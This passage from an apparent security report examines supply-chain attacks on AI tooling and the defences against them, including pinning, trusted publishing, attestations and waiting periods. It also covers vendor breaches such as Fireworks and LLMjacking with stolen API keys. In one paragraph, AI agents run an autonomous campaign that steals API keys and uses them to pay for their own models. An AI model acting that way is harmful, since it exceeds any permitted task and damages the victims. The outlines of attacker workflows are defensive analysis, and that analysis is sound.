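The download figures in the table cover different periods. Agent-framework's 192,534 monthly downloads average about 267 an hour. At that rate, a window as long as LiteLLM's would have meant fewer than 700 downloads across all versions. The harm per download could still be greater than LiteLLM's, since many agent-framework users presumably build on Microsoft's cloud and the malicious code requested new tokens from it.

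The LiteLLM release may have been caught quickly only because its code crashed machines. Trend Micro argues that better-written code would have gone unnoticed. The Telnyx release lasted over an hour longer, even though it was handled by PyPI's system for acting automatically on trusted researchers' reports. But three security companies caught the agent-framework release, and Help Net Security mentions no crash that alerted them, so some harmful releases are found without such a mistake.

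## What pinning, provenance and waiting periods prove

An operator that installed the newest LiteLLM around noon on March 24 received exactly the file that PyPI held under LiteLLM's name. Nobody had swapped or damaged it on the way, and it still stole credentials. People who call a package trustworthy may mean any of four things:

- Nobody has altered the file since someone recorded its contents (integrity).
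- The publisher it names did release it (authenticity).
- The stated process built it from the stated source code (provenance).
- Running it does no harm.

Each control supports some of these claims and leaves the others open.

| Control | Unaltered | From the named publisher | Built as stated | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash pinning | Yes, compared with the recorded copy | No | No | No |
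| Trusted publishing | No | Yes, from a named pipeline | No | No |
| Build attestation | Yes, it contains the file's hash | Yes | Yes, if nothing interfered with the build | No |
| Model signature | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Waiting period | No | No | No | Weak evidence, since nobody has raised an alarm yet |

### Hash pinning

Pinning means fixing the exact version of each dependency, and preferably its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Suppose the invented operator has checked a gateway package, the file f. A tool computes h = H(f), where H is a standard function such as SHA-256, and stores h in the project's list of dependencies. At every later installation the installer downloads a file f′ and accepts it only if

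H(f′) = h

Changing a single letter in the package changes the hash, and no known method can produce a second file with the same hash. Mozilla.ai's guide *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* explains that pip has an option to refuse any package without a recorded hash. The Python installer uv and JavaScript's npm write the hashes into a lock file, which lists every direct and transitive dependency.

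Pinning a version number alone gives less protection than pinning a hash. PyPI doesn't let a publisher replace a released file, so LiteLLM 1.82.6 remains the same file. Tags can move, however, so pipelines that had pinned Trivy by tag still received the attackers' code. Pinning the old code's hash would have kept those pipelines on the old code.

A hash check only shows that a file matches an earlier copy. If the operator had first recorded the hash of the harmful LiteLLM 1.82.8, every later check would have passed. The list of hashes must also cover every dependency. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which an agent skill's script named a dependency without a version. A reviewer could have read every line and found nothing, because the harmful version did not exist yet. Whoever published it later would have controlled what the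 script ran.

Pinning only direct dependencies can increase a project's exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated 12 months of updates to npm projects and found this effect in those with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, which made up 26 percent of the GitHub repositories it examined. The likely reason is that npm tries to share one copy of each package between everything that needs it. If the pinned version doesn't meet another package's requirements, npm has to install a second copy, whose own dependencies may still update automatically.

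That result doesn't apply to an application with a complete lock file. But a package cannot pass its lock file on to the programs that use it, so each program has to make its own. He and colleagues estimate that pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen npm packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30 percent, and by up to 75 percent if npm let packages pass on their whole pinned dependency tree.

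Pinning also delays fixes, because a pinned dependency receives none until somebody changes the pin. The operator must then decide whether to accept a new file, and the old hash does not help with that decision.

### Trusted publishing and build records

Trusted publishing replaces the stored publishing token that attackers stole from LiteLLM. PyPI and npm both support it, and it works as follows:

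1. The maintainers register a pipeline with the registry, usually by naming a code repository and a workflow file, which contains the pipeline's instructions.
2. When the pipeline runs, the platform that hosts it, such as GitHub, issues a signed identity token that names the repository and workflow. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity to another service.
3. The registry checks the token's signature and compares the names with the registration.
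4. If they match, the registry issues a publishing token that soon expires.

If a project publishes without a permanent publishing token, a malicious scanner can't steal one. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff announced that LiteLLM would move to this method. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway and publishes it this way, claims in its guide that the method "eliminates the attack vector entirely." The TanStack attack in May tested that claim.

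The pipeline can also use its identity to sign a record of the build, called an attestation, which contains the package's hash and identifies the source repository, workflow and build platform. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that ties a signing key to the pipeline's identity for a short time, and it records the signature in a public log. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how this arrangement spares projects from guarding a permanent key. To verify the attestation, an operator recomputes the package's hash, checks the signature and compares the repository and workflow with the expected ones.

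An operator that required a provenance attestation could have refused the March release of LiteLLM, which the attackers uploaded from outside the project's pipeline. But LiteLLM had published no attestations before the attack, so the same requirement would have ruled out its earlier releases too.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found signed provenance on at least one release of about 43 percent of the sampled npm packages and 40 percent of those on PyPI. The samples contain only packages that release regularly, so the shares across each registry are probably lower. Among npm packages, 51.4 percent of the popular ones had signed provenance, compared with 25.9 percent of those drawn at random.

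A record helps only if somebody checks it. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro retroactively applied the rule to 41 malicious releases that attackers had published with stolen credentials, and it flagged 17. It could not flag the others because their packages had no earlier evidence. With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own.

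The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It prevented installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had manually published one security fix, version 6.3.1 of the semver package. In the axios package, the attackers' version 0.30.4 carried the same evidence as the maintainers' 0.30.3 except for the email address on the publishing account, which an attacker could have left unchanged.

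The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how much a build record can be trusted. Build Level 1 requires that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted platform to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another uses, change a later build's environment, or access the key that signs the records. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2.

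### Signed models

A model is usually a folder of large files, including the weights, the settings and the vocabulary. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing such folders. The tool hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, either with the publisher's own key or through Sigstore. An operator that downloads the model recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. The check fails if a weight has changed, a file is missing or a program has been added.

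An operator can pin a Hugging Face model to one exact version of its repository, which keeps the files the same from one download to the next without requiring a signature. But if an intruder had already replaced the weights, the operator would pin the replacement. A signature from a publisher whose identity the operator already knows would reveal the swap.

A publisher's signature on model weights doesn't show what data the publisher trained the model on or whether the weights contain a hidden trigger. The publisher could also sign a build record of the training, but outsiders could rarely check it by retraining the model, because retraining a large model costs too much and two runs seldom produce identical weights.

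### TanStack's valid attestations

TanStack used trusted publishing, and its packages carried npm provenance. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes, all with valid attestations.

TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how an outsider proposed a change to the project's code, and an automated check of package sizes ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it. The code left altered files in a cache that the project's workflows shared. Almost eight hours later a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files from the cache, and they took its identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow had skipped its own publishing step because its tests had failed.

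To conclude from such an attestation that a package is safe, an operator needs four premises:

1. The signature on the record is valid.
2. The record correctly names the repository, the workflow and the build platform.
3. Nothing except the named source code and its declared inputs affected the build.
4. That source code and those inputs are harmless.

TanStack's packages met the first two and failed the third. The provenance record correctly identified the workflow that had run, but that workflow was running a stranger's code. A check for the expected repository and workflow would therefore have passed.

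The failure was less serious for SLSA than reports at the time suggested. The Hacker News quoted a StepSecurity researcher who said that the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations, and Level 3 is meant to guarantee the third premise. The signatures were valid, but the platform that produced the signed records did not meet Level 3. In its reply, SLSA argues that the attack broke all three isolation rules and that a Level 3 platform would have kept the altered cache out of the release. The reply comes from the people who publish the levels and describes no test on such a platform, but its argument follows from the rule against shared caches.

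SLSA Build Level 3 would not have fixed the size check, which ran a stranger's code with the project's permissions and could have exposed other secrets. No build level establishes the fourth premise either. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, spent a long time gaining the maintainer's trust, became a maintainer, and then released harmful code. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether a change went through the required review, which would make such an attack harder, but reviewers can still approve a well-disguised change.

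Endor Labs blamed TanStack for registering its whole repository with npm instead of a single branch and workflow file. A narrower registration is sensible, but it would probably not have stopped this attack. TanStack and SLSA report that the token came from the release workflow on the main branch, which a narrow registration would have had to accept.

Both workflow runs failed while npm was receiving packages from them, so an alert on that combination could have caught the releases within minutes. TanStack admits that the failures were luck, since the attackers' code happened to break the tests. A rebuilder, an independent party that builds packages from the same source on its own machines, might also have exposed the attack. The altered cache would not have reached the rebuilder, so its packages would have differed from the ones on npm.

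TanStack also points out that npm didn't require anyone to approve each release. Once a project registers a workflow, any code that runs inside it can obtain the right to publish. InfoQ (2026) reports that some commentators therefore called trusted publishing a double-edged sword. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through a project's own trusted publisher. TanStack's 84 versions presumably account for most of them, so the count doesn't show that trusted publishing fails often, but it does show that trusted publishing doesn't remove the attack route entirely.

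### The case for waiting

A waiting period, or cooldown, blocks any release younger than a set age. If a harmful release stays on the registry for a time t and the operator's tools wait for a time w, the tools can pick it up only if t is longer than w. The argument for waiting is that t is usually short.

The measurements support waiting periods. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, whose argument for cooldowns Willison (2025) relayed, examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. Datadog Security Labs reports that the axios attack lasted about three hours and an attack on the build tool Nx about four. The LiteLLM attack in March lasted 2 hours 32 minutes, and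 the Telnyx attack 3 hours 42 minutes.

These figures include only detected attacks. An undetected hijacked release has no removal time, so the true share of attacks that a week's wait would stop must be lower than 40 in 41. The XZ backdoor was public for about five weeks before an engineer found it. The harmful Paperclip skills described earlier stayed up for three weeks, and many people had installed them while they were still harmless, so no waiting period would have blocked those installs.

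Most of the common tools now support waiting periods. uv has accepted a relative age such as "1 week" since December 2025, and npm added a minimum release age in February 2026. Since January 2026, pip has been able to exclude releases published after a fixed date, and it has accepted relative ages since version 26.1. In all three, the operator chooses the setting. pnpm has applied a one-day wait by default since version 11, but its defaults also allow a younger release when no older one fits the request.

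Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, gained a cooldown, or waiting period, in July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 135 (about 9 percent) of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had turned it on by the end of April 2026. None had abandoned it altogether, and seven days was the most common choice. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason, and a warning from a code-checking tool often prompted the change. Adoption is probably much higher now, because GitHub made a three-day wait the default in July 2026 (Willison, 2026).

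### Three objections to waiting

The first objection is that somebody has to install a release before anyone can discover the harm. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, and that the system cannot last if everyone does it. Suppose that reports did depend only on the number of installations. LiteLLM's first report came after 79 minutes, so if a share c of installers had been waiting, it would have come after roughly

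79 / (1 − c) minutes

If 90 percent of users wait, reaching that number of installations takes about 13 hours. If 99 percent wait, it takes five and a half days, which is longer than a one-day waiting period but shorter than a one-week period. LiteLLM is unusually popular, though. Microsoft's agent-framework normally gets about 267 downloads an hour, so the same number of installations would take three weeks even if nobody waited.

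The formula is too pessimistic if researchers examine new releases without waiting for victims. A commenter in the Lobsters forum thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* says that scanners regularly find malware on PyPI before users report it, though much of that malware is crude. Recent cases mostly fit this pattern. Security companies found the agent-framework release, and outside researchers reported TanStack's within about half an hour. LiteLLM's March release is the exception, since a user noticed it when his laptop crashed. The objection therefore holds for attacks that scanners miss, where a universal wait would mostly postpone the harm.

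The second objection is that malicious code can lie dormant until the waiting period has passed. Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to do this, and Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls time a weak proxy for trust. Sonatype sells package screening and so has a reason to say this, but XZ shows that the problem is real. The problem is limited because dormant code is still in the file, where a scanner may recognize it. An intruder with a stolen token also risks losing it by waiting, so acting at once has been the better plan so far. It will be less attractive if most operators wait a week.

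Exemptions partly address the third objection, that urgent fixes arrive late. Dependabot's security updates skip the wait. pnpm, npm and uv let the operator exempt particular packages, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the installed version has a published advisory. Without an exemption, a seven-day wait would have left a Langflow installation vulnerable for six days after attackers began trying to exploit the flaw.

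Automatic exemptions work only if the tool can identify a release as a security fix. GitHub added the LMDeploy advisory to its main list three days after the project published it. During those three days, a tool that relied on the list would probably have treated the fix as an ordinary update. Staff therefore still need to follow the advisories for internet-facing programs and override the wait by hand.

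### Mirrors, scripts, build machines and outbound traffic

An internal mirror is a private registry from which an operator's machines install packages. If it holds only versions that staff have approved, a harmful release has to get past a reviewer before it reaches any server. Linux distributions have long worked this way. On Debian, new uploads normally spend 2 to 10 days in a section called unstable before they move to testing. A mirror that copies every new release automatically gives none of this protection, and it may keep serving a harmful version after the public registry has deleted it.

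npm packages can include scripts that run during installation. TanStack's harmful versions used one, by way of an extra dependency, so an installer with scripts turned off should have left the code dormant. Turning them off breaks some legitimate packages that need to compile a part of themselves. It does nothing about code that runs later. The harmful releases of LiteLLM and agent-framework ran when a program loaded them or when Python started, and the Guardrails AI release ran on import.

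A short-lived build machine starts clean, runs one job and is then deleted. Malware cannot persist on it, but within seconds it can steal any credentials the job holds. Running each stage on its own machine protects more, because a scanning job then holds no publishing token for malware to steal. LiteLLM adopted this separation after March. TanStack's size check and release also ran as separate jobs, but the attackers' files passed from one to the other through a shared cache.

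The best way to restrict outbound traffic is to allow only a short list of addresses. The credentials stolen in the LiteLLM compromise went to a lookalike domain that no such list would have included. A list of forbidden addresses is weaker. The TanStack malware sent stolen data through the file service of a privacy-focused messenger, which companies are unlikely to block, according to The Hacker News. It could also fall back on storing data in repositories on GitHub, which most build machines need to reach. Neither kind of list would have stopped the attackers from publishing, because a release job must be able to reach npm.

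### The controls against four hijackings

The table below applies these controls to four of the hijackings. Each entry is an inference from how the attack worked, since nobody has replayed the whole set with the controls in place. Santos-Grueiro measured the waiting period and one form of attestation checking, pnpm's rule, on a larger set of attacks. The publisher is responsible for adopting trusted publishing and separate build machines, and the installing operator is responsible for the other controls. Telnyx would have almost the same entries as LiteLLM, because its publishing token leaked the same way.

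| Control | Trivy, March 19 | LiteLLM, March 24 | TanStack, May 11 | agent-framework, November 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash pinning | Yes, a moved tag does not change the recorded hash | Yes, the older version stays in place | Yes, if the lock file predates the attack | Yes, the older version stays in place |
| Trusted publishing | No, moving a tag needs no registry token | Probably, if scans ran apart from publishing | No, TanStack already used it | Unknown, since nobody knows how the attacker got in |
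| Checking attestations | No for the tags, which point to source code with no build record | No, LiteLLM had published none to compare | No, the attestations were valid | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Seven-day wait | Partly, it stops the new version but may miss moved tags | Yes, PyPI acted within 3 hours | Yes, reports came within half an hour | Probably, scanners caught it, but the removal time is unpublished |
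| Mirror of approved versions | Yes, if pipelines fetch the scanner from it | Yes, unless staff approved it that day | Yes, unless staff approved it that day | Yes, unless staff approved it that day |
| No install scripts | No, the code ran inside the scanner | No, it ran on loading or at Python's start | Probably, it ran from an install script | No, it ran at Python's start |
| Separate short-lived machines | Partly, a scan without publishing keys has less to lose | Yes, if Trivy's theft from the pipeline is the true cause | No, the shared cache linked the machines | Unknown, the route in is unexplained |
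| Short list of outbound addresses | Probably, unless attackers can write to a listed site | Yes, the lookalike domain would not be on it | Partly, GitHub remained as a way out | Partly, requests for cloud tokens go to addresses that builds need |

The entry for moved tags and waiting periods depends on how Dependabot measures the age of GitHub Actions releases. According to *Package managers need to cool down*, it counts from the date of the commit behind the tag, not the release date. A tag created 100 days ago but released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait.

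LiteLLM's October release would change the table in two places, because the attacker started and approved it inside the project's own pipeline. Trusted publishing would have accepted the release, and an attestation would have named the right repository and workflow. A waiting period would still have kept it out, because LiteLLM withdrew the harmful build within hours.

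## Stored secrets and how far one breach spreads

The hijacked releases of LiteLLM and agent-framework searched machines for keys, and the harm they could do depended on what those keys opened. The reach of a credential is all the systems, data and tenants that its holder can get to. Four properties determine it:

- what the credential opens, such as one folder or a whole cloud account
- what it permits, such as reading files, changing them or creating more credentials
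- where its holder can use it from, which may be anywhere or only certain machines
- how long it works

### Two keys to the same conversations

Suppose the invented operator now has 20 tenants, each with 10,000 stored conversations. It hires an outside company to sort the conversations by topic, one tenant's folder per hour. The operator could give that company a permanent key that can read the whole store from any address, or it could issue a new key every hour that can read only the next folder and then expires.

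A thief who copies the permanent key can read all 200,000 conversations, plus whatever the tenants add until somebody cancels the key. A thief who copies a one-hour key can read at most 10,000, and only within the hour. But an intruder who stays on the company's machines can collect each new key as it arrives. After h hours he can have read

min(h, 20) × 10,000 conversations

In 20 hours he has been through every folder, so short-lived keys help most when somebody notices the intruder quickly.

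The conversations may themselves contain credentials, because people paste passwords into chats. If D(c) is everything that credential c opens directly, its full reach is

R(c) = D(c) ∪ ⋃ R(c′), taken over every credential c′ stored in D(c)

The operator can find D(c) in its own settings. R(c) depends on what is in the data, which usually nobody has checked. If a single conversation in A's folder contains a password for the operator's release tools, the one-hour key can lead to access to every tenant. Something similar happened to the code editor company Cursor in October 2026.

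### The two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks AI runs and trains open models for other companies, including Uber as of July (Fireworks, 2026). *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes the company's two bulletins about the breaches. On October 6 Fireworks found somebody using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs, in some customers' evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys and tokens.

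Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or requests. On November 9, after the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated, Fireworks added account and billing information to the list of accessed data. For a limited number of customers, it also added datasets and incomplete model weights.

The update described a second breach, which came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on October 23. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that this intruder reached tens of thousands of files.

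Three customers have traced incidents of their own to Fireworks:

| Customer | What it had entrusted | What the intruder reached | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Access to storage holding driver's licenses | License images and the text extracted from them | Nearly 150,000 drivers |
| Notion | Chat transcripts to classify, and some of its model traffic | Transcripts | Under 1 percent of workspaces |
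| Cursor | A key to a bucket of recorded coding sessions | The sessions, then internal tools and the extension marketplace | Up to 5,000 users received a tampered extension |

The number of drivers comes from Inc. Russia. An earlier tally of state filings in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* was only 16,236 because several large states had not published theirs.

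### Why Uber's alerts stayed silent

Uber says in a filing with Iowa's attorney general, quoted by ITPro, that it created the storage for the vendor's work and that its cloud security team oversaw it. The vendor's credentials gave access to nothing else at Uber. Alerts were on, but none fired, because the intruder used valid credentials and "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system."

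An alert can detect only theft that differs from ordinary work. Uber had given Fireworks access to read license data, so using a valid credential to read that data looked normal. The filing's mention of data flows suggests that the requests may have come through Fireworks' own systems. If so, restricting the credential to Fireworks' addresses would not have stopped the intruder.

The volume might still have looked unusual. If a vendor needs 2,000 new licenses a day and its credential is capped at 4,000 a day, copying 150,000 licenses takes 38 days. Such a cap helps only when the vendor's normal daily volume is far below the number of licenses stored.

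Fireworks says it began to contain the breach on October 6. The intruder read Uber's data on October 7, but Fireworks did not tell Uber about the problem until October 9. Uber then cut its data connections. It could have done so on October 6 if it had known, though Fireworks may not have realized by then that the intruder could reach Uber's data.

Uber's notices differ on where the data was. CNA's *Uber says US drivers' license data stolen in data breach* reports that the California notice describes access to Uber's account with the provider, while the Iowa filing describes storage that Uber managed. Both could be true, but the difference matters because whoever controlled the storage could have set a daily cap or deleted old images.

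### Notion's transcripts and Cursor's marketplace

Notion used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that showed customers how they used Notion's AI, according to a Notion notice quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks told Notion of the incident on November 2. Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data at Fireworks, and four days later Fireworks warned that intruders might have reached customer data. The deletion came too late to prevent a theft in October.

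UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that the transcripts held everything the user had typed and every reply. Notion had therefore sent whole conversations to an outside company to tell customers how they used the product. Arghire notes that most of the transcripts could not be tied to a particular customer. They are therefore less useful to a thief, unless the text names somebody, but Notion also cannot warn everyone who wrote them.

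At Cursor, one stolen key led to others. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarizes Cursor's account of the chain:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only bucket of recorded coding sessions. The intruder used the key to copy the sessions.
2. Some sessions contained credentials that nobody had removed. They concerned fewer than 0.01 percent of customers.
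3. The credentials opened online tools that Cursor's staff used, including some support records. Users had sent further credentials to support.
4. On October 29 the intruder used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

Cursor's key gave read-only access to just one bucket, but its reach extended to up to 5,000 developers' computers. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the malicious extension sent out details of each computer and added the attacker's login key. The damage was limited because the remote connection failed on most machines, as the code had errors and one step needed administrator rights.

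David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the three incidents. Uber's dates fit the first breach. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, links Notion's transcripts to the cloud provider, which suggests the second breach. Cursor's key could have leaked in either. Fireworks blames a financially motivated group, but UNN reported that nobody had identified the October 24 attackers.

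David also notes that Fireworks has not said how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* and Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* both say that the credentials belonged to an employee, but the bulletin calls them only "internal Fireworks credentials."

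### Fourteen platforms in about a month

Read and McCarthy's *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (2026) lists nine AI and developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, including Fireworks and the hosting company Northflank. By November 3, the two Wiz researchers had added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), published four days later, reports that Wiz's total had reached at least 14, with kernel.sh and Blacksmith as the latest additions.

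The total includes disclosures of very different sizes. According to Allam's *Security Disclosure* (2026), an intruder reached the environment variables of some of Trigger.dev's customers. Zeabur's October breach covered 321,810 accounts and more than 3.2 million environment-variable records, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026). Zeabur, whose website lists seven employees, will close by December 31.

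Many of the attackers looked for environment variables. A hosting platform has to give each customer's program its keys in readable form, so the platform must be able to decrypt them, and an intruder with the platform's rights can do the same. Northflank told customers to assume that every variable had been decrypted. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) adds that the warning covered every kind of secret customers stored there, and that Northflank referred them to Wiz's report because it contained similar network addresses. That hints at a connection, but Wiz found no flaw shared by the incidents and too little evidence to blame them all on one group.

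### How thieves turn a key into money

Much of this theft leads to LLMjacking, the use of stolen access to AI models at the owner's expense. Researchers at Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). The provider treats a thief's requests as ordinary use and bills the customer. A thief who doesn't need the model can sell the access instead.

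Resellers run their own gateways, which Google's researchers call LLM Mixers, to pool stolen keys, meter each subscriber's use and forward requests to the real provider. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one called Jet Night, which offered unlimited use for about $60 a month when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. One supplier of keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

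Wiz traced two companies' keys stolen through one of the affected platforms, and Infobae reports the timings. In both cases, the first unauthorized use came 30 minutes after the theft, as a single request from a home internet address. That address was testing several organizations' keys at once. The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day it received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second key, which had some restrictions, turned up after seven days in what looked like a resale pool. One address used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. The same version of the same program had tested both keys.

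A victim who hears of the breach within a day or two could therefore still cancel a key before the expensive phase. But two cases are too few to rely on, and the small test requests are hard to spot among a busy company's own. An operator that accepted its key only from its own servers' addresses would have refused the request from the home address, and a thief who sees a key fail has little reason to keep it.

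Limiting the number of requests is a poor way to limit the bill because the cost per call varies widely. The victim in Google's case paid about $2 a call. Wiz estimated that the calls made with its two keys would cost more than $100,000 in total at list prices, or roughly 6 cents per successful call.

Some attackers use stolen credentials to fund further theft. AI agents broke into programs such as LiteLLM and Dify from October 3 until Amazon disrupted the campaign on November 5. The agents extracted API keys and used them to pay for the models they ran on. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the operators told the agents to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. The evidence comes from records that the agents sent to Amazon's decoy servers, and Amazon could not verify every theft they describe.

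### Whether a specialist keeps secrets better

An operator can store its own keys or trust a specialist vendor with them. Those who favor the vendor argue that it employs security staff, watches its systems around the clock and repairs a flaw once for all its customers. Northflank's engineers reviewed Wiz's alert within a minute and installed a first fix 19 minutes after the alert arrived, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Few small operators could respond that quickly.

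Companies that manage their own keys lose many of them. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports that Wiz found that 65 percent of 50 AI companies had leaked secrets on GitHub. ETN's *Tekoäly varasti 50 000 digitaalista avainta* describes a campaign in November 2026 that stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers in ten days, nearly 3,000 of them keys to AI services. The attackers used a flaw that had been public since December 2025 and that these operators had still not fixed.

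The case against the vendor is that it stores every customer's secrets in one place. Intruders took over two accounts at Qubole, a data-processing company, in October 2026 and used them to enter the clouds of dozens of customers, according to Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii*. A larger collection of secrets also attracts more effort from attackers. The attackers in a campaign uncovered by Amazon prioritized gateways that held keys for several providers, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*.

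A single customer might not care how many others share its vendor, as long as the vendor is safer than its own systems. Let p be the yearly chance that thieves take a key from the company itself, and q the chance that they take it from the vendor. If the key exists only at the vendor, the company's risk changes from p to q. If both hold a copy and the two risks are independent, the earlier reasoning about dependencies puts its risk at

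1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p at 5 percent and q at 1 percent, this comes to about 6 percent, so even an excellent vendor adds risk. The specialist argument is sound for a vault that replaces the company's own storage, but not for a model host or a testing platform, which needs an additional copy. Uber, Notion and Cursor all kept their own systems and gave Fireworks access as well.

Nobody can reliably estimate q because Wiz's list contains vendors that had a breach, and there is no matching count of those that did not.

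The damage from a vendor's breach also depends on what the vendor stores. Braintrust, whose platform companies use to monitor their AI products, stores customers' keys to model providers. In May 2026 an intruder got into one of its accounts. TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach* reports that Braintrust had found one affected customer but asked every customer to replace the keys stored with it. Thousands of people may have had to replace keys because nobody could rule out a theft.

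Mixpanel, which measured traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, held no such keys. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that attackers breached Mixpanel in November 2025 through a deceptive text message. OpenAI says the attackers exported limited information identifying some of its users, but no chats, passwords or API keys. The attackers could use that information to write convincing phishing messages, but not to directly access OpenAI's systems or its customers' accounts.

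### Narrow, short-lived credentials

The standard alternative to a permanent key is a role, a set of permissions that the customer defines in its own cloud and lets a named vendor account use. The vendor requests a temporary credential for each job, as in trusted publishing, so it stores no permanent key.

Qubole's customers used this method and still lost data, because the intruders controlled accounts that the roles trusted and could request new credentials. Some of the roles were no longer in use, but the customers had never removed the trust. Expiry only stops a thief who can't request new credentials, so an operator should list every vendor that can request them and delete the roles that no current job needs.

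Roles also need narrow permissions. In one case Cloudflare investigated, intruders obtained a token from a build pipeline. The token covered a whole account, worked from any address and had no rate limit. The Columbus Post reports that the intruders sent about 400 requests in an hour to copy databases, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded.

Restricting a key to certain IP addresses is easy when both ends are fixed servers. It stops a thief from using the key elsewhere, but not an intruder inside the vendor's network, whose requests already come from an allowed address. Many vendors also send requests from address ranges they share with other cloud customers, or change their addresses without notice.

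### Encryption keys that the customer holds

An operator can encrypt its files so that a vendor needs the operator's permission to read them. Each file has its own data key, encrypted with a master key that stays in the operator's key-management service. To open a file, the vendor sends the encrypted data key to that service, which checks the vendor's identity, records the request and returns the decrypted data key.

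Someone who steals the vendor's disks or backups gets only encrypted files. The operator can cut the vendor off by withdrawing one permission, and can see in its own log which files the vendor opened. But an intruder who has the vendor's active permissions can request data keys just as the vendor does. The encryption also doesn't protect keys stored in environment variables, because the hosting platform has to pass them to the running program in readable form.

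A more modest step is to make secrets unreadable where nobody needs to read them. The hosting company Vercel lets customers mark variables as sensitive. According to iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* (2026), after an April 2026 breach that began with an AI tool used by a Vercel employee, the company advised customers to review and replace secrets in variables marked "not sensitive," which implies that it believed the others were safe.

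### Spending limits

The limit should be in money because the price of a call varies so much. If the invented operator caps each key at $500 a day and takes seven days to notice a theft, it loses at most about $3,500, plus the cost of any calls the provider counts late. An alert without a cap gives less protection. The victim in the Google case was losing about $2,000 a minute, so if nobody read the alert email until morning, the loss could reach several hundred thousand dollars.

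If the whole service shares one cap, a thief who uses it up also shuts out tenants A and B. The operator therefore needs a separate key and cap for each tenant, although this will occasionally cut off a tenant with an unusually busy day. Limiting the request rate also helps. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service began to slow the requests.

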